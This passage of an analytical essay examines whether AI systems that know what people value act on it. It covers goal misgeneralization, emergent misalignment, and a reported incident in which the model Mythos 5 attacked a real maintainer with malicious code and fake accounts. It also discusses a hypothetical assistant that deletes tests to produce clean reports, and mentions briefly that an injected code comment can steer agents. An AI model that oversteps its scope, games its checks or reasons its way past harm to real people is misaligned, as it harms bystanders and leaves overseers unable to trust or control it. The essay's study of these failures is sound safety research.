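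To find out what their agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so it seems to have learned to move right, not to reach the wall. But the training method's "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow from each position, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The coin's presence made no discernible difference to its estimates. As with Belrose and Pope's hospital planner, the scores that one part gave to situations weren't enough to predict what the whole system would do.

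When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it, and more variety helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level went on to pursue coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game that Langosco and colleagues also tested, in which the agent had to find cheese. The agent kept favoring the usual corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

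We can't tell whether the CoinRun agent knew about the coin and didn't care. The coin was on the screen, but the agent may not have registered it, and nobody can ask a game-playing network what it ought to do.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024) investigated this by training helper programs to decide, moment by moment, whether the agent or an expert should control the character. A helper given the screen image called in the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper given only the agent's internal activations called in the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), usually near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations didn't represent the coin. A probe trained to find the coin in the activations would test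 this more directly, because a helper can fail to use information that is there.

If they are right, the CoinRun agent lacked the relevant knowledge. The maze network that Turner and colleagues studied is a better example of a network having information that doesn't control its behavior, since some of its channels tracked the cheese and it still tended to head for the corner. But knowing where the cheese is differs from knowing that someone wants you to fetch it. These games show that a network without a goal module can keep its skills and pursue the wrong thing. Neither network understood anything about people, so we can't tell from these games whether a network that understood what people want would do the same.

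### What badly behaved language models still know

Language models have knowledge of human values, and in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of training can change how they behave across many subjects. Models trained to give answers containing insecure code began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Some declared themselves Nazis. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the researchers presented the insecure code as educational.

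The educational version also taught the models to write insecure code, so the original version probably taught them something more, about the sort of character who slips security flaws into a program without warning the user.

This training may have distorted the models' ideas of right and wrong, or it may have left those ideas intact and changed what the models did. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) provide some evidence in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code.

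At each stage, they scored the models' replies to 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse or dangerous advice. They also asked the models to choose between decent and harmful courses of action, and to say whether they were themselves harmless or harmful. These are the averages on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

| Training | Replies | Choices | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
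| Wrong trivia answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The reply scores overstate how badly the models usually behave, because the researchers counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. The original models averaged 0.07 on that measure.

After the bad training, the models rated themselves as more harmful, which suggests that they still used the word much as people do. If the training had reversed their idea of harm, they would presumably have called themselves harmless. The trivia models may have rated themselves this way only because they had learned to give wrong answers, and "harmful" would have been the wrong answer for the original model. This explanation works less well for the models trained on code, which also rated themselves as more harmful.

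The second round of training produced something closer to a gap between what the models knew and how they acted. The two smaller trivia models went back to choosing decent options and describing themselves as mostly harmless, but their worst replies stayed fairly harmful. The full-size model recovered much better, and the score for its replies (lower is better) fell from 0.80 to 0.18. These results don't measure the gap exactly, because the questions put to the models didn't cover the same situations as the tests of their behavior.

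In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) tested whether a misaligned model still had ethical knowledge by trying to repair it. He trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to hack code, then had it judge whether its own replies were ethical and used the ones that failed as examples of what to avoid in further training. This restored good behavior whichever stage of the bad training the repair started from, and Kolář concludes that the model could still tell right from wrong.

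But the paper also describes the method as relying on a frozen copy of the model. If that copy did the judging and was made before the bad training, the experiment shows only that the original model could tell right from wrong. The bad training also did little damage. Models scored 85 for alignment without the extra step and 91 with it, and the separate scoring model sometimes gave 85 or 90 to replies it merely disagreed with.

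Optimists and pessimists about AI risk both cite emergent misalignment. Optimists point to how widely the effects of the training spread, and hope that good habits will spread as widely as bad ones. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this may make relatively weak AI systems more useful than they had expected. Pessimists point to how little training it took. Training on 800 wrong trivia answers greatly changed how GPT-4.1 behaved but apparently left its understanding of harm intact. Training on 800 correct answers then undid most of the damage in the full-size model, so its behavior seems easy to change in either direction without much change in what it knows.

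Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it would be cleaner to question an unchanged model about something it is in the middle of doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a study of this kind, which it introduces in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In July 2026, the institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation with simulated tools. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its work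 so far, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that continuing the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications.

### Reasons to expect them to generalize together

The CoinRun results give some support to Belrose and Pope's point that neural networks usually generalize well. An agent that saw a misplaced coin in 2% of its training levels could have learned to chase coins only in levels that looked like those, and to run right everywhere else. An enormous number of such rules would have fitted the training levels perfectly, but the agents mostly learned something simpler and closer to what the researchers wanted.

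Someone who still expects most goals to be bad can accept that simple rules deserve more weight than complicated ones, but reply that most simple rules are bad too. This may be true of some goals, but if it were true of neural network training in general, people would see far more failures than they do.

Belrose and Pope's argument doesn't show that knowledge and behavior generalize equally well. In the invented example, the assistant still acted correctly on most of the new jobs, but its answers stayed correct much more often than its actions did. Real models might have the same gap. They have been trained on many discussions of whether it is wrong to sabotage a stranger's work, but have probably had less practice at refraining from sabotage when it would help them finish a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training in good behavior may have generalized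 better to direct questions than to tasks like that.

Carlsmith makes a different argument for optimism in an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He points out that language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness in pretraining, before developers have finished shaping their motives. Humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so natural selection couldn't have made their ancestors want it. Carlsmith grants that a model can have a concept without being motivated by it, and refers to Bensinger's genie. But he argues that learning the concepts so early makes it more likely that a model's motives will be built from them.

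This seems right but incomplete, because pretraining also teaches a model many concepts that developers don't want it to pursue. The coding assistant learns both what programmers want and what a clean test report is during pretraining. If an automatic check then rewards clean reports, the assistant may end up pursuing those instead of what programmers want.

Carlsmith also objects that some people treat an AI's bad behavior in a new situation as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behavior there as a sign that it is easy. In the invented example, anyone who learns something from the 300 jobs should also learn something from the 630.

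He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how accurate an AI's motives need to be. He accepts that if an AI pursued some long-term outcome as hard as it could, even a slight error in its values might lead to a world that people would find worthless. But he wants developers to build an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, not one they would trust to run the future. Such an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, and its motives can be somewhat strange on other inputs.

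He illustrates this by comparing an AI motivated by honesty with one motivated by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that also produced honest behavior in training. The second AI can be safe if the two concepts agree in the situations that matter. Similarly, Sally's friends can trust Bob even if he and Sally, both honest people, disagree about what honesty requires in some bizarre hypothetical case.

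Carlsmith thinks small differences of this kind matter less when an AI uses a concept to rule out actions than when it tries to maximize something. A program can recognize cats well enough for ordinary purposes even though specially altered pictures fool it in ways they wouldn't fool a person. If it were asked to produce the most catlike image possible, the small errors in its concept of a cat might matter much more. In Carlsmith's view, refusing to lie is more like recognizing a cat than like producing that image.

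Assistant C might be acceptable by Carlsmith's standard, since the company can avoid giving it the complete control that would lead it to delete tests. Carlsmith regards limiting what an AI can do as part of keeping it safe, so safety doesn't have to depend entirely on the AI's motives.

The same standard is a reason to distrust an average. If the assistant's gap is 2% on familiar jobs and 30% on new ones, and new jobs make up 1% of its work, its overall gap is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 2.3%, which is almost the same as its gap on familiar jobs. A company would need to know how much damage the assistant could do on new jobs before deciding whether 2.3% was good enough.

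Carlsmith says the AI has to choose the right option, not just recognize it. He suspects that choosing will generalize about as well as classifying pictures does, as long as the training examples are accurate and the AI isn't faking good behavior. The Mythos 5 replays are evidence against that comparison, because the model classified the attack correctly when asked and still went ahead with it.

The incident fits another part of his essay better. He had noted that when models misbehaved, they mostly seemed to be finishing a task or pursuing some other recognizable goal, and Mythos 5 was apparently trying to complete its exercise. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power, though he gives it a better chance of working than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

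### Gaps without indifference

A gap between what a system knows and how it acts doesn't by itself show that the system doesn't care. If the coding assistant says that a programmer wants to keep her tests and then deletes them, it may have only a weak grasp of what she wants. Asking it "Would she mind?" directs its attention to her wishes, so it may give an answer it couldn't have reached while working on the code.

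In the AISI study, the gap between models' answers and their behavior depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The other three of the six may have been less sure of what they were doing than their answers about harm suggested.

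A system may also have understood the situation differently while it was acting. During the original incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. Similarly, a soldier who fires at what he believes is a cardboard target isn't showing indifference to human life, even if a person is behind it.

It matters how a model concludes that a person isn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether a software project's maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was invented, though many real programmers keep such files. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model in the comparison. The researchers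 call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

In the textbook agent, U has no influence on P, so the agent doesn't become more confident that a victim is imaginary because a real one would be inconvenient. An entangled system lacks this separation, and in Mythos 5 the drive to finish seems to have affected its conclusions about the world. If so, its mistake about the maintainer resulted partly from what it was pursuing, which makes the mistake a poor defense against the charge that it didn't care. Anthropic also found biased reasoning in a separate incident involving Mythos 5. It couldn't identify a single cause in the model's training, but it found that such reasoning had become less common in its models over time.

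The replays are harder to interpret than the incident itself because the maintainer in them really was simulated. A model's suspicion of this was therefore correct, even if its arguments were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it suspected a simulation so often.

The remaining possibility is a lapse, in which the system has the right information but doesn't use it. Some of the attacks seem to be lapses. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the model may have kept working toward its target without considering the maintainer, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

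If a lapse is the whole explanation, a reminder should help. The 16 clarifications were reminders of a sort, but Mythos 5 still continued its attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25. The order had far more effect than information about the person the model was going to harm. It may just have been harder to overlook. If not, the result suggests that what Mythos 5 was allowed to do influenced it more than what would happen to the maintainer.

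A larger test by the same researchers gives another reason to doubt that these were only lapses. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, and when it held back, its written reasons were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5 tried this in only 1% of its runs. Its main reason for holding back was that the attack would be harmful or out of scope, though it was also more likely to suspect that its alignment was being tested. The knowing–acting gap counts a run as good behavior even if the model stopped only because it couldn't create an account, so it can make a model look more caring than it is.

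## Whether greater capability pushes networks to separate goals from knowledge

Mythos 5 gave bad arguments that its victim was imaginary, apparently because it was trying to finish its exercise. Letting goals influence beliefs like this is a handicap, because a system that misjudges the world will often fail to achieve its goals. Training might therefore push more capable networks toward the textbook agent's design, with an accurate P and a separate U. If so, the objection that Bensinger's argument doesn't apply to entangled systems holds only for now.

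### Networks that learn to search

A network might come to resemble the textbook agent if it learned to search for plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective.

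The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training, not one that somebody wrote, so it can be wrong in the way the CoinRun agent's aim was. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to search for red things instead of doors.

They argue that search pays off when a network has to deal with many different situations. Training can either prepare a response to each situation in advance or build a general ability to work out responses on the spot. With the letters slightly changed, their model of this choice is:

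effort per situation = (T − f(x)) ÷ N + x

T is the total effort that training can apply, and N is the number of situations that each need their own strategy. x is how much the network searches when it meets one of these situations, and f(x) is the training effort needed to make it capable of that much search. Suppose T is 100 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best x is 1, so the network relies almost entirely on prepared responses. With ten, the best x is 5. With 20 or more, it is 10, and all the training effort goes into the ability to search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that its simplifications are questionable.

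Training also tends to favor simple solutions, and a short procedure for solving any maze can be simpler than a list of every turn in a large one. But Hubinger and colleagues also give two reasons to expect less search. A limit on how long the network may run favors prepared responses. Training improves a network in small steps, and a search procedure may not help until most of it is in place. The limit on running time matters less than it did in 2019, because developers now train models to reason at length before answering.

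A network that searched over plans would need some way to score them, which would give it something like a U but not necessarily a goal slot. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a smaller agent inside it. The weights used to score plans might also contribute to other computations.

### What a competent agent must know

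The case for expecting capable networks to have an accurate P is stronger. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at many multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the chances of moving between them never change. The agent can see which state it is in, receives a goal, such as going to the storeroom, pressing a button and then coming back, and chooses actions without randomness. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

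Let p be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of p from the agent's choices alone, with an error no larger than:

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If p is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. The estimate becomes more accurate as n grows, even for an agent that often fails.

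The method gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, a warehouse robot might face a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. The robot can press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then have it open more than k times. It has to choose a button before it touches the door. When k is 6, a good robot presses red, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. When k is 7, it presses green, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. From the switch at 7, an observer can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time without looking at the robot's weights.

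Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents broke the assumptions, since each failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything around them. The result doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only the immediate outcome of their next action, because Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the environment's probabilities.

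None of this shows that a network develops its own store of goals, because the goal is given to it as an input. It also doesn't show that the world model has its own part of the network. A network that mixes goals and knowledge together could meet every condition of the theorem. The world model's information is somewhere in the rule that turns situations and goals into actions, and Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses it to plan.

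The result does help Bensinger's argument in another way. If an agent's environment includes people, the agent must know how they will react to be good at many long tasks that involve them. Like Christiano's question-answerer, it could use that knowledge for or against them. At least in the theorem's simple environments, an agent needs knowledge to be competent at many goals, but it doesn't need to favor any of them.

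### When goals change and problems stay the same

Evolution offers another reason to expect separation. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that simulated networks evolved separate parts when the goal kept changing in a particular way. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues explain that each new goal has to share its sub-problems with earlier ones. For example, a circuit might first have to detect when two conditions both hold, and later when at least one does. If it checks each condition in a separate part, it can adapt by changing only the step that combines the results. Changing goals in this way also made evolution much faster, and the 2009 paper explains why with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. However, a later attempt to repeat one of the 2005 simulations, with a neural network, didn't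 reproduce the reported result.

Language models train under somewhat similar conditions. Users want very different things, but their requests draw on the same knowledge of code and people, so keeping the current request separate from that knowledge should help. This pressure applies only to goals that vary. If every coding exercise rewards a clean test report, storing that aim separately has no benefit, and training might build it into everything the assistant does. An engineer could then easily change the assistant's current task but would have trouble locating the aim of producing clean reports.

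### The cost of keeping goals separate

Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) that AIs that keep goals separate from knowledge are too inefficient to be the normal case. His claim concerns a finished AI that can switch to any other goal while it runs, and he doesn't dispute that people could build an AI with any goal. Some readers thought he was attacking Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and he agreed that he needed a word other than "orthogonality".

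Two hypothetical robots deliver packages in a building with 100 rooms, each with four doors. One robot has a map, a planner and a list of the reward for each room. The other has learned a policy, which is just the best door to take from each room to reach the kitchen.

| | Factored robot | Robot with a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stores | 400 facts about where doors lead, 100 reward values | 100 choices of door |
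| Computes before each move | Up to 4,096 routes, if it looks six doors ahead | One lookup |
| Must change if packages now go to the mailroom | Two reward values | Up to 100 choices, learned by practice |

For one destination, the learned policy needs much less storage. But a robot that kept a separate policy for each of five destinations would store 500 choices, as many numbers as the factored robot. For all 100 rooms, it would need 10,000. The factored design therefore saves space when there are many goals, though it still needs more computation before each move. Millidge expects different AI systems to settle at different points between these extremes.

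He also points out that a network trained on only one reward ignores information that doesn't help it earn that reward, so the kitchen robot may never learn where the mailroom is. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model needs to capture only what matters for its purpose. A very specialized AI might therefore not know what people value, but not knowing would hardly count as caring.

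Language models don't have this kind of ignorance, because their pretraining covers almost everything people write about. A large part of the resources a factored system needs goes toward learning information with no bearing on its current goal, and AI companies have already spent those resources on pretraining.

The remaining issue is how much computation planning takes. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge distinguishes working out the best action on the spot from relying on a shortcut learned in training. Heylighen points out that no machine can examine every possibility, which is one reason to need such shortcuts. Millidge expects advanced AI to rely mostly on them and to do some planning, as people do when a problem is new or important. The Go program AlphaGo also combined the two, using a trained network to suggest moves and a search to check where they led.

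He thought a transformer's fixed number of layers would make it hard to fit a powerful search into the computation of a single word. But he allowed that a model might search over many words, by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Today's reasoning models write at length before they act, so the fixed number of layers is now weaker evidence against learned search.

### Plans inside networks

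Researchers have found some learned planning, most clearly in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network represents a plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. It also learned to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

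*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network does this. Each of its 96 channels has a grid of activations laid over the board. High activity on one square of a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it cuts off the end of a path that runs into an obstacle. The weights that extend the paths reflect how each move changes a box's position, so they form part of a model of the game, even though the network was trained with a model-free method. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

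Some of the other channels mostly track where the targets are. Changing them would presumably change the network's representation of the targets' locations rather than its goal, much as editing the maze network's channels may have changed its representation of the cheese's location. None of the groups of channels that Taufeeque and colleagues describe represents the aim of getting boxes onto targets, though they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The network seems to have that aim only in the sense that its weights start paths at the targets. So it learned plans and part of a world model without, as far as anyone has found, learning a separate goal.

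The evidence from language models is more modest. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave five Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate the word "accountant". Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Switching off the internal features for the anticipated word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom shaped the rest of the line to suit it. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did this, choosing "rabbit" and then writing a line that led up to it.

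Plans also seem to become vaguer the further ahead they reach. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that two models' activations predicted their next few outputs much better than later ones. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a probe of GPT-OSS-20B predicted the next of four possible actions 66% of the time. The best probe predicted all of the next five actions correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. These results show what a probe can read, but *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cautions that a model may not use a plan that a probe can detect.

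Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that planning improves as models grow, which fits the prediction that training will produce some search. They don't suggest that the goals used in planning are stored separately from knowledge. The model anticipates "accountant" because the word fits the sentence, which doesn't require a lasting goal related to accountants.

### Whether larger models make more consistent mistakes

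Hägele and colleagues found no simple relation between a model's size and its incoherence, the share of its error that varies between attempts. If greater capability gave networks clear goals of their own, a capable model with a wrong goal should fail in much the same way every time, so its incoherence should be low.

Hägele and colleagues also tested something closer to learned search by training transformers of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to that point, but the consistent part of their error (the bias) shrank faster than the part that varied (the variance). The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

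The reply *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a wrong aim, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about a superintelligence with bad goals. It also points out that incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions in the Gemma 3 family. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, answered that trends in small systems have often continued in large ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. He added that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings that the paper highlights. But those two are the imitation experiment and a survey in which people ranked animals, organizations, AI models and famous humans by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed, so they are weak evidence about what happens inside a larger language model.

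Some incoherence is also easy to remove. When Hägele and colleagues averaged a model's answers over several attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. An assistant can't use averaging for actions it can't undo, such as deleting files.

They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind, but worry that it would dominate in a very capable model trained on a poor objective. For instance, if the training check only counts failing tests, a more capable coding assistant might delete those tests more consistently.

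Even a clear trend in these numbers wouldn't show whether a network keeps its goals separate from its knowledge. An AI with a separate goal store but an unreliable planner would make varied mistakes, and an AI without a separate goal store would make consistent mistakes if its habits always led it to delete the same test.

### Trained ways of working

Networks could also become very capable without organizing their thinking around outcomes. People debated this online in 2026 after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay doubting that AI models must pursue one narrow goal. A commenter who sympathized with him contrasted two programming agents. A consequentialist agent asks which actions would make it most likely that the software gets written, and notices that taking over the world is one option. An agent with "shaped cognition" has learned to do the kinds of things that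 produce good code. It may find no flaw in the argument for taking over the world, but it isn't moved to act on it.

The commenter granted that nobody could have put humans on the moon without reasoning backward from the outcome, but said that experts in most fields see what to do without much reasoning of this kind. Amodei's critic replied that reasoning about outcomes is so powerful that if one developer built an AI without it, another could build a stronger one with it. That may be true, but it concerns competition between developers and gives little indication of what current training methods will produce.

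The shaped agent is meant to be reassuring, but it also knows something without caring about it. If it can understand an argument for seizing power without being moved by it, it might also understand why a programmer wants her tests without caring about her reasons.

### Goals in the prompt

Today's language models fall between the factored robot and the learned policy, because users supply much of the goal. One reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* observed that such models can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which covers most goals a person might have. To that extent, the prompt works as a goal slot, since a user can replace "fix this bug" with "write a thriller about a saboteur" without changing any weights.

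The weights still hold the model's standing tendencies, such as what it refuses to do, how hard it tries and what it treats as success. Richens and colleagues' ideal agent has none of these, since it pursues whatever goal it receives. A real assistant that always refuses to help build a weapon fails completely at that goal, so it does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Their experiment suggests that such an assistant could still have an accurate world model. It may know how to do what it refuses to do. It may also know that a programmer wants her tests, even though training has taught it to treat something else as success.

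In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 responded far more to an order not to attack than to facts about the person it would harm. Developers have good reason to make models even better at following instructions. Doing so would separate the user's goal more cleanly from the model's knowledge, but it wouldn't by itself make the model act on what it knows about people the instructions don't mention.

### Separation at a late stage

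Soares predicts that goals will eventually separate out in systems far more capable than these, so none of this evidence tests his prediction directly. He is more confident that a superintelligence would behave as though it had one particular goal than that its internal structure would be clean. One reader asked why he expected even the single-goal behavior, since humans, the only general intelligence so far, seem to remain uncertain about what they want.

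Consistent behavior wouldn't show that P and U had separated, either. The textbook agent multiplies them, so an outcome with a 35% chance and a utility of 10 counts as much as one with a 70% chance and a utility of 5. An observer who saw only the agent's choices could have trouble telling whether it cared more about working software or was more optimistic about getting it.

Soares doesn't expect late separation of goals from knowledge to help people correct an AI's goals. He thinks that by the time a superintelligence had a goal slot, it wouldn't let anyone change it.

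## What happens when a system reflects on its own values

An AI might also change its goals and behavior through reflection, which is reasoning about its own values. In a network with many tendencies, some will conflict, and a capable network may detect the conflicts and try to resolve them. Some people who worry about AI think the difference between knowing a value and caring about it reappears here, because the system can know exactly what people value and still resolve its conflicts in favor of something else.

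### Two ways to settle one conflict

Suppose training has given the coding assistant one tendency to get tests to pass and another to respect the programmer's wishes. The two usually favor the same edit. Then the assistant meets a failing test that it can't fix, and notices that it can either keep the test or produce a clean report. It knows that the programmer wants the test kept, that tests exist to show whether software works, and that its training rewarded clean reports. It might reason in either of these ways:

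| | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why do I try to pass tests? | Why do I try to please programmers? |
| Answer | Programmers want working software, and tests help them get it | Pleasing them usually helped me finish jobs, and a finished job meant a clean report |
| Conclusion | Clean reports matter only when they serve the programmer | The programmer's wishes matter only when they help produce a clean report |
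| Policy | Keep the test and report the failure | Delete the test |

The assistant can take either route without being mistaken about what the programmer wants. The routes differ in which tendency the assistant treats as basic and which it treats as a means, and the facts it knows don't determine which is which.

Unlike Bensinger's machine, an entangled system may have no U to consult, so it has to judge using its existing tendencies, including the ones in conflict. A tendency that brings one question to mind first, or makes one answer seem satisfying, can determine the result. The assistant could also ask the programmer, but if it already leans toward clean reports, it may not think asking is worthwhile.

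Soares thinks the eventual behavior of early AI minds will depend on the details of how they resolve such tensions, and that developers who only try to build a mind that works are very unlikely to master those details. In a discussion of his view, one commenter imagined an AI that wants to make water and then learns that water can contain either ordinary hydrogen or a heavier form of it. The chemistry doesn't determine how the AI should respond. It might keep making one kind and undoing its work to make the other, decide that only heavy water counts, or spend 90% of its resources on heavy water and 10% on the ordinary kind.

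The details should matter most when the competing tendencies are about equally strong. If one is much stronger, many lines of reasoning may lead to the same result. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports something like this in three models. Coding agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to compromise either. This makes the result of a conflict somewhat more predictable than Soares suggests, at least for values that training has made strong. Outsiders could also exploit this by inventing a security problem in a code comment to get an agent to ignore legitimate instructions.

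### Endorsing one's own desires

If two tendencies conflict, it may be unclear which one shows what the system cares about. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered an answer for people in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He imagined an addict who wants a drug, also wants to refrain from taking it, and wants the second desire to win. Frankfurt called this last want a second-order volition. He contrasted this man with a "wanton", an addict who doesn't care which of his desires wins.

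In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), Frankfurt added that caring has to last. Someone who cared about something for only a moment would be indistinguishable from someone acting on impulse. People who care about something also identify with it, so they lose something when it does badly.

By this standard, the coding assistant might care about the programmer's wishes even when it deletes her tests, much as the unwilling addict takes the drug despite wanting not to. This conflicts with the plainer definition, under which caring depends on what governs a system's choices. The programmer has reason to prefer the plainer definition, since she loses her tests whether or not the assistant regrets deleting them. But an assistant that really wanted to act on its better tendency might, for example, ask her to make the test folder read-only before it starts work.

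Stating and defending its values isn't enough for a model to meet Frankfurt's standard. A skilled debater can defend almost any position, and a model can describe a good motive without wanting that motive to guide its actions. For example, o3's answers to METR about its plan to cheat didn't reveal whether it wanted to act differently. Many models also start each conversation with no memory of the last. This doesn't necessarily rule out lasting commitments, because the same weights could produce the same endorsement every time, but one eloquent answer is little evidence of a lasting commitment.

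Frankfurt's critics have asked why second-order volitions should have any special authority. The philosopher Gary Watson argued in "Free Agency" (1975) that they are just more desires. His objection is especially hard to answer for a trained network, because developers could reward a model for saying that it wants to be honest, and this might only add another tendency that has little influence over its existing tendencies to be honest or dishonest.

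### Why an AI might question its goals

Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, argues that AI systems will examine their goals even if nobody asks them to. LLM stands for large language model, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Herd imagines SuperClaude, a helpful, honest future agent with no hidden aims. It is evaluating a product for a user, so it sorts the reviews into real and fake. After each step it asks what the step was for, until it reaches the user's request. Normally it would then hand over the results, but the same habit could lead it to ask why it follows users' requests at all.

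Herd argues that an agent has a reason to examine its goal, even though doing so could lead it to abandon that goal, because it can also fail by misunderstanding the goal. A language model has no written goal to check, only the tendencies in its weights. It might conclude that it should be helpful in the way its developers intended. It might instead conclude that "following instructions" only means acting on earlier text, and that it can write such text itself without humans. Or it might decide that preventing harm comes first and requires forcing people to be safe.

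Herd accepts Belrose and Pope's objection to counting every possible goal. He counts only the plausible goals he can think of, and asks whether the intended one is more likely than all the others combined. He suspects it isn't, but calls the estimate "incredibly inexact". Listing the conclusions he can imagine a model reaching doesn't show how often it would reach them.

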